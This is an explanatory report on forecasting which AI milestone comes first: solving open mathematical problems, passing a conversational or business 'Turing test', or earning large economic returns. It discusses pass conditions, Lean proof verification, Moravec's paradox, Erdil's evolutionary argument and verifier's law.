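# Judging Which AI Milestone Comes First: Open Scientific Problems, a Modern Turing Test or Large Economic Returns

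## The three milestones and how AI systems are trained

An artificial intelligence (AI) milestone is an achievement that people name in advance so that they can later agree whether AI has reached it. Past examples include playing chess at champion level and passing the American bar exam. Most forecasters predict when AI will reach a single milestone, but some predict the order in which it will reach several. They ask whether AI will solve a famous open problem in mathematics or science before it can pass for a human in conversation, and whether it will do either before it brings in very large sums of money.

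Predicting which milestone will come first depends less on how fast the whole field moves than predicting when each will arrive. Two people may disagree by ten years about when AI will run a company and still agree that it will prove hard theorems first, because both think the usual ways of training AI suit proving theorems better than running companies. For example, in an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, the author gave roughly a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would prove arbitrary theorems better than the top human mathematicians, and expected AI workers that can reliably operate a computer to arrive significantly later.

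People also care about the order because they read some milestones as warnings of others. In November 2026 a mathematician released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be dangerous, called this result "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. But the same article raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof does not extend far beyond mathematics and code, so AI could solve the toughest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The other milestones should follow soon if Yudkowsky is right, but if the ability is that narrow, they could lag by years, and forecasters could infer very little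 from the proof about when they would arrive.

### The milestones

An open problem is a question in science or mathematics that specialists have stated but nobody has answered. The best-known list in mathematics is the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, offering $1 million for each solution. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a team at the AI company OpenAI settled a second by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of liquids and gases, "blow up" in some cases. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November, when Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's model. Biology, chemistry and physics also have open problems,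 but answering them usually requires an experiment as well as an argument.

The "modern Turing test" is harder to define because people use the phrase for two unrelated tests. One is an updated version of the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In this conversational Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and must say which is the person. Organisers may lengthen the conversations or choose more expert judges, but they still test the machine through conversation.

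The other is a business test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), he wanted to replace Turing's test with one in which an AI receives $100,000 and must turn it into $1 million by trading online. Suleyman named this the "modern Turing test", but this report calls it the business test. He meant it to detect what he calls artificial capable intelligence, which a news report quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* describes as programs that set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention. The AI does not have to convince a judge that it is human, and a fluent chatbot that manages inventory badly could pass Turing's test but fail the business test.

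Large economic returns, meaning money that people earn or save through AI, also come in two forms that are easy to confuse. An AI can earn money by itself, by choosing a product, setting the price, paying the supplier and ending the month with more than it had. Or an AI product can earn money for the firm that sells it. A writing assistant with ten million subscribers at $20 a month brings its seller $2.4 billion a year, even if it runs no business and subscribers correct every page by hand. The business test measures whether an AI can earn money by itself. AI companies' revenue measures what customers will pay for, which may be help with a job rather than the whole job. The claim that "AI has made a billion dollars" could therefore be true of AI products years before it is true of an AI working by itself.

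### What gives a milestone a date

Nobody can assign a date to any of these milestones until somebody writes its pass condition, the exact rule for deciding whether AI has reached it. The rule must specify the threshold, how much human help it allows, whether one success is enough, and who certifies the result.

The threshold is the size of the achievement. The milestone "AI becomes better than mathematicians" has no threshold. The Epoch AI essay supplies one by describing an AI that takes an arbitrary mathematical statement, searches for a proof or a disproof, and finds a correct one within 30 days, with higher average accuracy than any individual mathematician could manage in the same time. A threshold can also be a sliding scale. Steve Newman, a software engineer, suggests in Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* that observers track the percentage of online freelance jobs that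 AI can handle independently, or the length of the programming project it can finish alone, such as an hour's, a day's or a month's work.

The amount of human help is the condition that announcements most often leave vague. Alpöge was open about his role. According to his four-page note, as described in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as an AI's work, or as a mathematician's work with an AI, depends on how much steering the pass condition permits. Newman's own milestone, a good AI-written novel, allows no human editor, even though most human novelists have one, because an editor would make the result harder to interpret.

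The three milestones differ in how reliably an AI must succeed. A model that finds a correct proof after a thousand failed attempts has still solved the problem permanently, whereas a shop with one good month in a thousand would fail. Forecasters who compare "an AI solves X" with "an AI runs a business" have usually required a single success for the first and steady performance for the second without noticing. That difference alone favours mathematics in the ranking, before anyone compares AI systems' abilities.

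The date of a milestone can shift by years depending on who certifies it. Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026 as a file in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Under the prize rules, as summarised in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a solver must publish in a qualifying outlet, wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians before the institute will consider an award. A forecaster who relies on the Lean community would therefore date the milestone to November 2026, while one who relies on the prize could not date it before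 late 2028. The prize may take even longer, because the institute's president, Martin Bridson, has not decided whether an AI-assisted proof qualifies. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he told the BBC the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The Navier–Stokes announcement had already provoked the same dispute. Two days after it, De Domenico (2026) objected in *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet* that OpenAI had presented a proposed solution as a settled one.

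Forecasting sites have to write such rules down. On Metaculus (2024), a site where people post probabilities for future events, one question is about when an AI "operating independently" will settle a Millennium Prize Problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In a copy from June 2026, the median answer of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. That forecast may not have missed, since Alpöge steered the work and posted a note and a computer file instead of a journal article, but anyone who remembers only "Millennium problem, 2035" will think it was nine years off. Another question on the site, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), is only about order, and forecasters gave it 38% in November 2025. Its title doesn't specify how much human help is allowed, which matters when a mathematician and a model produce a proof together.

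Which of two milestones comes first can depend on how much human help the pass condition allows. Take two invented milestones, "an AI proves the Lantern conjecture" and "an AI runs a tea shop at a profit for a month". In March a mathematician picks a line of attack on the conjecture and a model fills in the rest of the proof. In June a different model runs an online tea shop at a profit for the whole month, with nobody stepping in. In October a third model proves the conjecture unaided, given only its statement. The proof comes first by three months if a person may choose the approach, but the tea shop comes first by four months if the proof must be done without help.

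Newman also objects to milestones of the form "an AI does X for the first time", because a first can be a fluke or a stunt that exploits a loosely written rule. He gives the example of the first published book by a computer. AI would have reached that milestone in 1984, when a program called Racter was credited with *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of stories, aphorisms and poetry. Racter was a simple special-purpose program with none of the abilities that authorship normally takes, and readers were interested in the book only because a computer had written it. Newman attributes early "passes" of the Turing test, some as far back as the 1960s, mainly to unqualified judges.

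Newman would tighten the rule in several ways. A theorem should count only if a competitive journal would want it regardless of who wrote it, and only if it came from a general system rather than one built for a single narrow domain. Even then, he would wait for several results across a variety of fields before concluding that AI had crossed an important line, because the first few might owe something to luck. This is sound advice for measuring ability, but it makes milestones harder to rank, because "several results in a variety of fields" has no natural date. Forecasters like firsts because they do have one. Even with these changes, Newman found few milestones that satisfied him. Milestones tied to paid work undermine themselves, because people stop posting a kind of freelance job once AI can do it, and rivals soon compete away any profit an AI trader finds. He thought only two items on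 his list met all his criteria: top marks in the Putnam mathematics competition and doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

Applying the rules for when a milestone has been met still takes judgment, so disputes over which milestone came first are often about grading. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which graded an expert survey covering 32 AI milestones, found it "hard and subjective" to say when AI had first achieved something.

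### How developers train the models

Most of the systems that might reach these milestones are large language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers that produce text a fragment at a time. Developers build them in stages, and each stage uses a different source of information about what makes an output good.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model to predict what comes next in a very large collection of recorded text and other data. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the continuation in the data more probable. Nobody marks anything as true or useful. The model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and the habits of many kinds of writer because all of these help it predict. Since it has been trained only to continue documents, a model fresh from pretraining may respond to a question with four more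 questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Human feedback helps to correct this. People rate a model's outputs, or choose the better of two, and developers use these judgements to train the model towards answers that people prefer. The usual method uses a formula to turn the preferences into a numerical score. The quality of this training signal depends on the raters' judgement. Although most raters can tell a helpful reply from a rude one, very few can tell a correct proof in number theory from a plausible wrong one.

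In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Suppose a model tries an algebra problem sixteen times and gets the right answer three times. The algorithm makes the sequences of words in those three attempts more probable and those in the other thirteen less probable. The score can come from people's ratings, so human feedback and reinforcement learning often go together. It can also be a verifiable reward, which a program computes without human judgement. For example, a program can run unit tests on the model's code, compare a number with an answer key, or check a proof.

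Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The Epoch AI essay uses R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as its example because DeepSeek described the method openly. DeepSeek rewarded R1 only for correct final answers, yet the model learned to write longer and longer chains of reasoning, and its reasoning improved with their length. One of the institute's writers estimated that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on this stage, while leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. The method also produces some of its own training data, because once a program has confirmed an answer, later models can learn from the working that led to it.

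An agent is a model that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model receives the goal and writes an action, such as a search or a command. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes the next action, and this loop may repeat hundreds of times. An early mistake can spoil everything after it, which is one reason a model that answers single questions well may still do badly at a week's work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found in February that agents had become more capable and reliable but remained prone to basic errors that limit their usefulness in many contexts.

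The business test requires an agent, while a conversation does not. Open problems fall in between, and developers have begun to use large numbers of agents on them. De Domenico reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from an internal multi-agent system of about 10,000 units.

### Lean and the statement check

A model that produces thousands of attempted proofs is of little use if mathematicians must read them all. Lean removes most of that work by checking proofs automatically. Leonardo de Moura created the language in 2013, and the Lean FRO, a non-profit he co-founded, has developed it since 2023. Programmers first wanted it to check that software would work as intended, and mathematicians adopted it soon afterwards.

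A Lean file has definitions, a statement and a proof. De Moura (2025) introduced Lean in a talk with the definition of an odd number, which also serves as an example here. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. The statement to prove is that the product of two odd numbers is odd. The proof multiplies 2a + 1 by 2b + 1 and rearranges the product as 2(2ab + a + b) + 1, which has the form 2k + 1 with k = 2ab + a + b. The user writes these steps in Lean, and a small part of the software, the kernel, checks that each follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. If a step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

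Suppose the author mistakenly defines an odd number by n = 2k. The statement in the file still reads "the product of two odd numbers is odd", and it still has a valid proof, because 2a times 2b is 2(2ab). Lean would accept that proof, but it would show that the product of two even numbers is even.

Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement in the file. A person must still confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians meant, which is called the statement check. Software can compare two formal statements, but it cannot compare a formal statement with the original problem, which is expressed in papers and lectures in ordinary language and notation and depends on a good deal that specialists take for granted. An AI model could translate the problem into Lean, but somebody would then have to judge the translation. On the Lean project's public leaderboard for AI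 systems, reviewers likewise look carefully at each new problem before accepting it, while software alone verifies the solutions.

The Riemann proof shows the procedure at full scale. It ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but the statement it proves is short and was in place before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the library's version. When Alpöge's file appeared, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only that statement, and two independent programs confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly. Members of the Lean community describe two standard objections to a doubtful claim of a proof, which are that the statement has been changed or that the proof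 assumes extra axioms. The matching guards against the first. On the second, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without error and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Hindustan Times nevertheless reported in late November that nobody outside the two teams involved had yet confirmed the statements of the Riemann proof or of a new Navier–Stokes proof that Alpöge had posted the same day with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The joint statement of 21 November, which does not cover the Navier–Stokes proof, contradicts this report on the Riemann proof. The joint statement deserves more weight because it comes from the people who did the checking and describes how they did it.

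The checking software could itself contain a mistake, and Lean has had bugs. As a safeguard, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but this possible conflict of interest matters little because the result came from the checkers and dozens of other people reproduced the compilation.

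Lean is therefore about as good a check as a forecaster could want on whether a proof is correct. It does not check whether anyone understands the proof, and Alpöge admits that he does not yet follow all of his. It also does not show how much of the work a person did, so a pass condition that depends on this has to rely, in the Riemann case, on Alpöge's own account of how he and Claude divided the work.

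## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines

Most people who rank the three milestones for the first time will put the open problem last. Almost any adult can chat with a stranger, and many can run a small shop, but the world's best mathematicians failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. If tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines, AI should learn to make small talk first, run a shop second and prove famous theorems much later.

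AI researchers have doubted for decades that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard" as one of the field's fallacies and contrasts it with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that "easy things are hard". Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying ten-digit numbers with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph. People struggle to do the multiplication in their heads but can easily draw the boxes. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at locating the cats until the 2010s.

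### Moravec's observation

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known statement of this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In the early 1970s, reasoning programs were doing well and robots were doing badly. *On logic and generative AI* (2024) reproduces a passage from the book in which Moravec thought that some creators of reasoning programs attributed the difference to the abilities of the people who went into robotics. He concluded instead that the roboticists had the harder job. Computers could play checkers or take an intelligence test at an adult's level, but giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about was difficult or impossible.

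Moravec's paradox is that reasoning, which people find hard, is easier for machines than perception and movement, which people find easy. People now often state it as a much stronger rule, that whatever people find hard is easy for machines, and the reverse.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for a very long time, and the human brain has large, highly developed regions for both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this account, people don't notice how hard seeing and moving are because they do both so well, and their own clumsiness at reasoning leads them to overestimate its difficulty.

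In a 1998 article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec ranked human abilities by how soon he expected machines to match them. He imagined the abilities as a landscape and computer performance as a flood rising over it. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century. He therefore expected machines to prove theorems well before they could match people in social interaction, and he already had an example. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks at Argonne National Laboratory and proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. If the pass condition accepts any open problem and any kind of program, a machine reached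 the scientific milestone 26 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Erdil's argument from evolution and data

Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks Moravec's explanation captures something important but is incomplete. He starts from how little information a person inherits. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each. The human genome holds a few hundred megabytes, over a hundred thousand times less, so genes cannot set each connection individually. They can specify the brain's general layout, how it learns and some basic instincts, but each person has to learn the rest after birth. In AI terms, natural selection produced the network's design and its training method, and the training happens during a person's life.

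Erdil then attributes every difference in performance between a brain and an AI model to computing power, data or algorithms. He estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, or 10^23 to 10^25 over the roughly one billion seconds before a person turns 30. Leading AI models already use at least that much computing power, and they train on far more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime. He concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for the tasks that people still do better.

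Erdil expects those better algorithms only for skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is highly valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to become dominant in a laboratory. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but abstract reasoning is too new. Communication is old, but Erdil argues that an animal gains little from being good at it when its companions are bad at it, so selection did little to improve it until human culture began to develop rapidly. The argument also assumes that better designs were there to find, since extra time would not have helped if natural selection had reached the best one early. Erdil admits he has no decisive evidence for this.

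Erdil uses the differences between people at a skill as a proxy for how strongly natural selection acted on it, which can't be looked up directly. Where selection has acted strongly for a long time, he expects nearly everyone to perform at a similar level. For example, no one's metabolism is ten times more efficient than another person's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. He adds that people judge difficulty by the gap between ordinary and outstanding performers, which is why they think chess is harder than walking. The comparison only works between people with equal training, and Erdil treats it as one signal among many.

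Even so, this proxy is the weakest part of the argument. Under a copy of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that walking seems easy only because people have forgotten how they learned it, and that gymnasts and basketball players show how widely physical skill can vary. Another replied that running is a fairer test because humans have always done it. This commenter argued that the fastest marathon runners take about two hours and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long, but an ordinary person with 4.5 times as long to think would still lose to a top chess player. The reply doesn't settle much, because running is judged here by time and chess by who wins, and the walker would also lose every race.

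People may also perform alike just because a task is simple. Nearly every adult can add 3 and 4, so the proxy would imply that natural selection had perfected addition and that machines would master it late.

Erdil (2025) argued in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that AI should reach human level first on tasks where it has more of a data advantage and less of an algorithmic disadvantage. He meant this as a rule for tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, where forecasters have no trend to extend.

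### What the argument predicts for each milestone

Erdil's argument applies most clearly to proofs. Abstract reasoning is recent in evolutionary terms, mathematicians differ enormously in what they achieve, and skill at research is unlikely to have helped anyone's ancestors survive. The obstacle is a shortage of good examples of research to train on. Erdil expected developers to pay people to write examples and to generate others artificially. In December 2024 he predicted that AI would automate the abstract reasoning parts of mathematics and science early, along with software engineering and arts such as novels and music.

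The two halves of the rule give conflicting predictions for commerce. Erdil thinks large-scale management is a new skill that people are particularly bad at, with massive differences between the best and the rest, which suggests early automation. But he also expects the shortage of training data to be particularly severe, and he sees social and legal reasons for people to keep the top jobs. He therefore predicted that AI would make managers much more productive without replacing them. That implies AI will prove theorems before it passes the business test. Running a shop with shelves to stack would take even longer to automate, since Erdil expects work that demands dexterity, such as plumbing, surgery and car repair, to be automated later. The argument implies little about AI companies' revenue, because a company can sell help with whichever tasks its models do well.

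It is less clear how hard conversation should be for machines. Erdil counts language as a recently evolved skill and finds it unsurprising that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots. But people were reading each other's moods and intentions long before anyone wrote a proof, which may be why Moravec ranked social interaction among the hardest skills for machines. Most adults also converse about equally well, which by Erdil's proxy makes conversation a late milestone. However, people have recorded an immense amount of language, so a model can train on far more of it than any person could read or hear. A forecaster could therefore expect proofs first by emphasising evolution, or conversation first by emphasising data. The second forecast is somewhat more plausible for the conversational Turing test, because text messages leave out faces, voices and gestures, the oldest parts of the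 skill.

### Whether the paradox comes from the choice of examples

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI and vice versa. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it. A test would rate a sample of tasks by how hard each one is for people and for AI, then plot one rating against the other. He argues that researchers who say the paradox holds are thinking only of tasks their field considers interesting, which are either easy for people and hard for AI or the reverse.

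Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing soccer, interest researchers because people show that the skill is possible. Tasks that are hard for people and easy for AI, such as searching the web, attract investment because the tools are useful. Hardly anyone discusses tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, although programmers deal with thousands of them. Tasks that are hard for both also get little attention, because nobody makes progress on them. Narayanan's examples include identifying hit songs, predicting stock prices, deciphering lost scripts and solving the thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved to be "NP-complete". Computer scientists have strong reasons to think no computer will ever solve every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly.

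An invented example shows what this selection does. The table scores eight tasks from 1 (trivial) to 5 (close to impossible).

| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for machines | Do researchers discuss it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two photographs is brighter | 1 | 2 | No |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 2 | 1 | No |
| Clear a stranger's dinner table | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Play soccer in a park | 2 | 5 | Yes |
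| Multiply two ten-digit numbers | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Find one page among a billion | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Pick next year's hit songs | 4 | 5 | No |
| Read a lost script | 5 | 4 | No |

Correlation runs from −1, when one score always falls as the other rises, to +1, when they rise together. Across all eight tasks it is zero, so knowing how hard a task is for people doesn't help predict how hard it is for machines. Across the four that researchers discuss, it is −0.8, which looks like strong support for the paradox, but only the choice of tasks has changed. Adding two more trivial tasks to the full list, each scoring 1 and 1, raises the correlation from zero to about +0.24, so the figure for "all tasks" depends on how many trivial ones are included.

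The same selection can happen in anyone's memory. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. A computer that beats a grandmaster but needs a person to move the pieces is easy to remember. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding 2 and 3, or hard for both, such as forecasting a war, are less memorable. Someone who reasons from the memorable cases will conclude that human and machine abilities are opposites, when the full range of cases might show only that they are weakly related. A weak relationship is enough to reject the intuition that famous theorems must come last, but it gives no reason to expect them to come first.

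The selection objection weakens Erdil's argument much less than it weakens the popular version of the paradox. He claims only that how hard a task is for people is weakly related to how hard it is for machines, and he has separate reasons for expecting machines to master particular tasks early or late.

### Whether reasoning is a separate skill

Narayanan's other main objection does apply to Erdil. When Moravec called reasoning easy for machines, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs follow explicit rules and work well in closed domains like chess, where the rules are complete. They fail in open settings such as law or scientific research because reasoning there needs common sense, which believers in the paradox class as hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill. Moravec himself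 said it works only because much older abilities support it, and a machine might need those abilities too.

The Riemann proof poses a problem for part of this argument, because Claude supplied key steps without having a body or an evolutionary history. It shows that a machine can acquire whatever such a proof requires without first learning to walk or fold laundry. It doesn't show that reasoning can do without common sense, because Claude may have picked up a good deal of common sense from its training text. The proof fits better with Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains, since mathematics has exact rules, unlike choosing a shop's stock.

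Narayanan also warns against relying on Moravec's paradox to predict what machines will find hard. Researchers cited computer vision as a standard example until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. The main scientific ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, and the delay was largely due to a lack of suitable chips. Narayanan thinks the same could happen in robotics at any time. Erdil's argument is consistent with a late breakthrough in vision, since he predicts an order and not a date, but a forecaster who relied on it in 2010 would have had no warning.

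### Evidence from real jobs

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how automation spreads, but it comes fairly close to the test that Narayanan describes. The researchers took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves, and collected up to two realistic examples of each. Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted each example, and people with experience of the work scored the results. The models produced something usable without edits 60% of the time. The rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that took people ten times longer, and in roughly half of the occupational groups the researchers could not distinguish the effect of task length from zero.

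If the time a task takes is a fair measure of its difficulty, difficulty for people barely predicts difficulty for AI, and the slight relationship is the opposite of what the paradox implies. Anthropic found something similar among its users. Claude succeeded at 66% of tasks that require a college degree and 70% of those that require less than a high school education.

Neither result comes from a fair sample of all tasks. Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical work and kept only tasks on which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, estimated that a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. That removes many tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. Deleting the rows for two such tasks, the dinner table and the soccer game, from the invented table moves its correlation from zero to about +0.4. Anthropic's users presumably bring Claude tasks they think it can do. Length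 is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a job can take all day because it is tedious.

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, took the opposite approach and built the theory into a ranking of occupations. Three AI models scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on each of four factors, with 2 meaning the easiest to automate:

- performance variance (PV): how much trained workers differ, as a proxy for weak evolutionary pressure;
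- data abundance (DA): how many digital examples of the task exist;
- tacit knowledge (TK): how little the task depends on know-how that people cannot easily put into words;
- algorithmic efficiency gap (AG): how small the human brain's built-in advantage is.

Each task's score is the average of the four, and an occupation's score is the weighted average over its tasks:

E = Σ w × (PV + DA + TK + AG)/4 ÷ Σ w

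The weight w is 2 for an occupation's core tasks and 1 for its other tasks. An occupation with one core task scoring 1.75 and one other task scoring 0.25 would get (2 × 1.75 + 0.25)/3 = 1.25.

Management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed fields, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Among single occupations, online merchants ranked near the top, which would suggest that an AI might pass the business test soon.

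But nobody has validated Schaal's index against what AI can do. His main check was a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier index by Eloundou and colleagues, which also relies on ratings of tasks, by GPT-4 and by people, rather than attempts to perform them. The models that did the scoring agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.81, but models trained on similar text could easily share the same mistakes. Schaal used no human raters, one of the three models returned usable scores for only about 60% of tasks, and he acknowledges that examples in his instructions may have influenced the results.

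A deeper problem is the instructions, which told the models to give the lowest AG score to tasks that require significant physical manipulation. Riggers and quarry workers predictably ended up at the bottom. The instructions also used trading strategies as an example of high variance, and so of easy automation, because top traders earn far more than average ones. But Narayanan puts predicting stock prices among the tasks that are hard for everyone, and some of the gap between traders is probably luck. Because Erdil's theory determined how the models scored the tasks, the index's agreement with his predictions is weak evidence that he is right.

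### How much a forecaster can rely on

Erdil's prediction about mathematics has held up so far. He made it almost two years before the Riemann proof, when many forecasters expected such results to take much longer. But this is only one success, and models were already improving quickly at mathematics when he wrote, so a forecaster could have reached the same conclusion without any theory of evolution.

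His rule is also hard to apply. A forecaster can find out roughly how much training data exists for a task, but can't directly measure the brain's algorithmic advantage. Erdil infers that advantage from cases where AI does worse than people despite having more data and computing power. For a task that no AI has seriously attempted, the forecaster has to rely on the skill's evolutionary age and how much people differ at it. Those clues help distinguish theorem proving from plumbing, but are little help in distinguishing theorem proving from running an online business.

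Research mathematics and management look much the same on Erdil's criteria. Both are new, people differ widely in their ability at both, and both lack good training data. Yet he expected AI to take over large parts of mathematical research but mostly to assist managers. His reasons were partly social and legal, but he also thought developers could create the missing data for research. Narayanan's remarks on law suggest why that should be easier in mathematics than in business. An AI cannot write millions of legal arguments and learn at once which were good, and the same is true of management decisions. But a program can check a proof as soon as a model has written it in Lean.

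## How cheaply success can be checked

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei turns the advantage of a fast, automatic check into a general rule. He starts by observing that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take as much work to check as to do, and some are much harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

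Verifier's law is Wei's claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He adds that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". A task is verifiable to the extent that it meets five conditions:

- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- scale: many checks can run at the same time;
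- low noise: the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- continuous reward: the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei argues that a model learns most when it gets many scores and each one carries a lot of information. He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests. Checking the Lean statement is work of this kind, since one check serves for any number of attempted proofs.

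Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a shorter list in November 2025 of what an AI needs to practise a task. The environment must be resettable (the AI can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). Wei's conditions cover most of this but leave out resetting. A chess program can always return to the opening position, but an AI running a shop can't undo the loss of customers by starting again.

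Matthew Barnett had already used similar reasoning to rank milestones in February 2025, in the Epoch AI essay that forecast superhuman theorem proving by the end of 2027. He expected AI to surpass people at what he called pure reasoning tasks. These tasks, which include writing proofs, have a lot of relevant information in the pretraining data, and a program or a reliable AI judge can easily check their solutions.

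Barnett thought that most paid work meets neither condition and would therefore lag. In video editing, his example, instructions for the software are easy to find online, but hardly anyone has written down how an editor knows that a frame looks right, and feedback on a single editing decision is expensive and infrequent. Physical work is slower still, since a robot arm may need several minutes to try loading one dish into a dishwasher.

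### Proofs, conversations and businesses compared

The table gives rough judgements of how well a short proof, a five-minute conversational Turing test and an online business that runs for 90 days meet Wei's and Karpathy's conditions.

| Condition | Proof in Lean | Conversation | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure of success | Yes, after the statement check | Partly, since judges differ | Yes, if profit is the measure |
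| Fast check | Seconds | Minutes | Months |
| Many checks at once | Limited by computers | Limited by human judges | Limited by money and customers |
| Low noise | Yes | No | No |
| Ranks attempts | No | Only over many conversations | Yes, in dollars |
| Resettable | Yes | Yes, with a new judge | Only in part |
| Automatic score | Yes | Only if a model replaces the judge | Yes, from the accounts |

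Success in the business test is easier to check than one might expect, because the accounts give an objective, automatic score. The score also distinguishes a small loss from a large one, which Lean cannot do for failed proofs. However, the test takes time and money, and luck can affect the result.

The longer each check takes, the fewer attempts can be judged. If checks ran one at a time for a year without a break, there would be time for about 3.15 million proof checks at 10 seconds each, about 105,000 conversations at five minutes each, or four business trials at 90 days each. These figures are illustrative, and a very long proof would take far more than 10 seconds to check.

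A developer can run many business trials at once, but 1,000 trials at $100,000 each put $100 million at stake. Matching the 3.15 million proof checks would take about 790,000 businesses running at any one time, with some $79 billion at stake in each round. Many of them would compete for the same customers, so their results would no longer show how well one such business does by itself. Extra money would not shorten the 90-day wait for final scores, so the developer could use those scores to improve the model only about four times a year.

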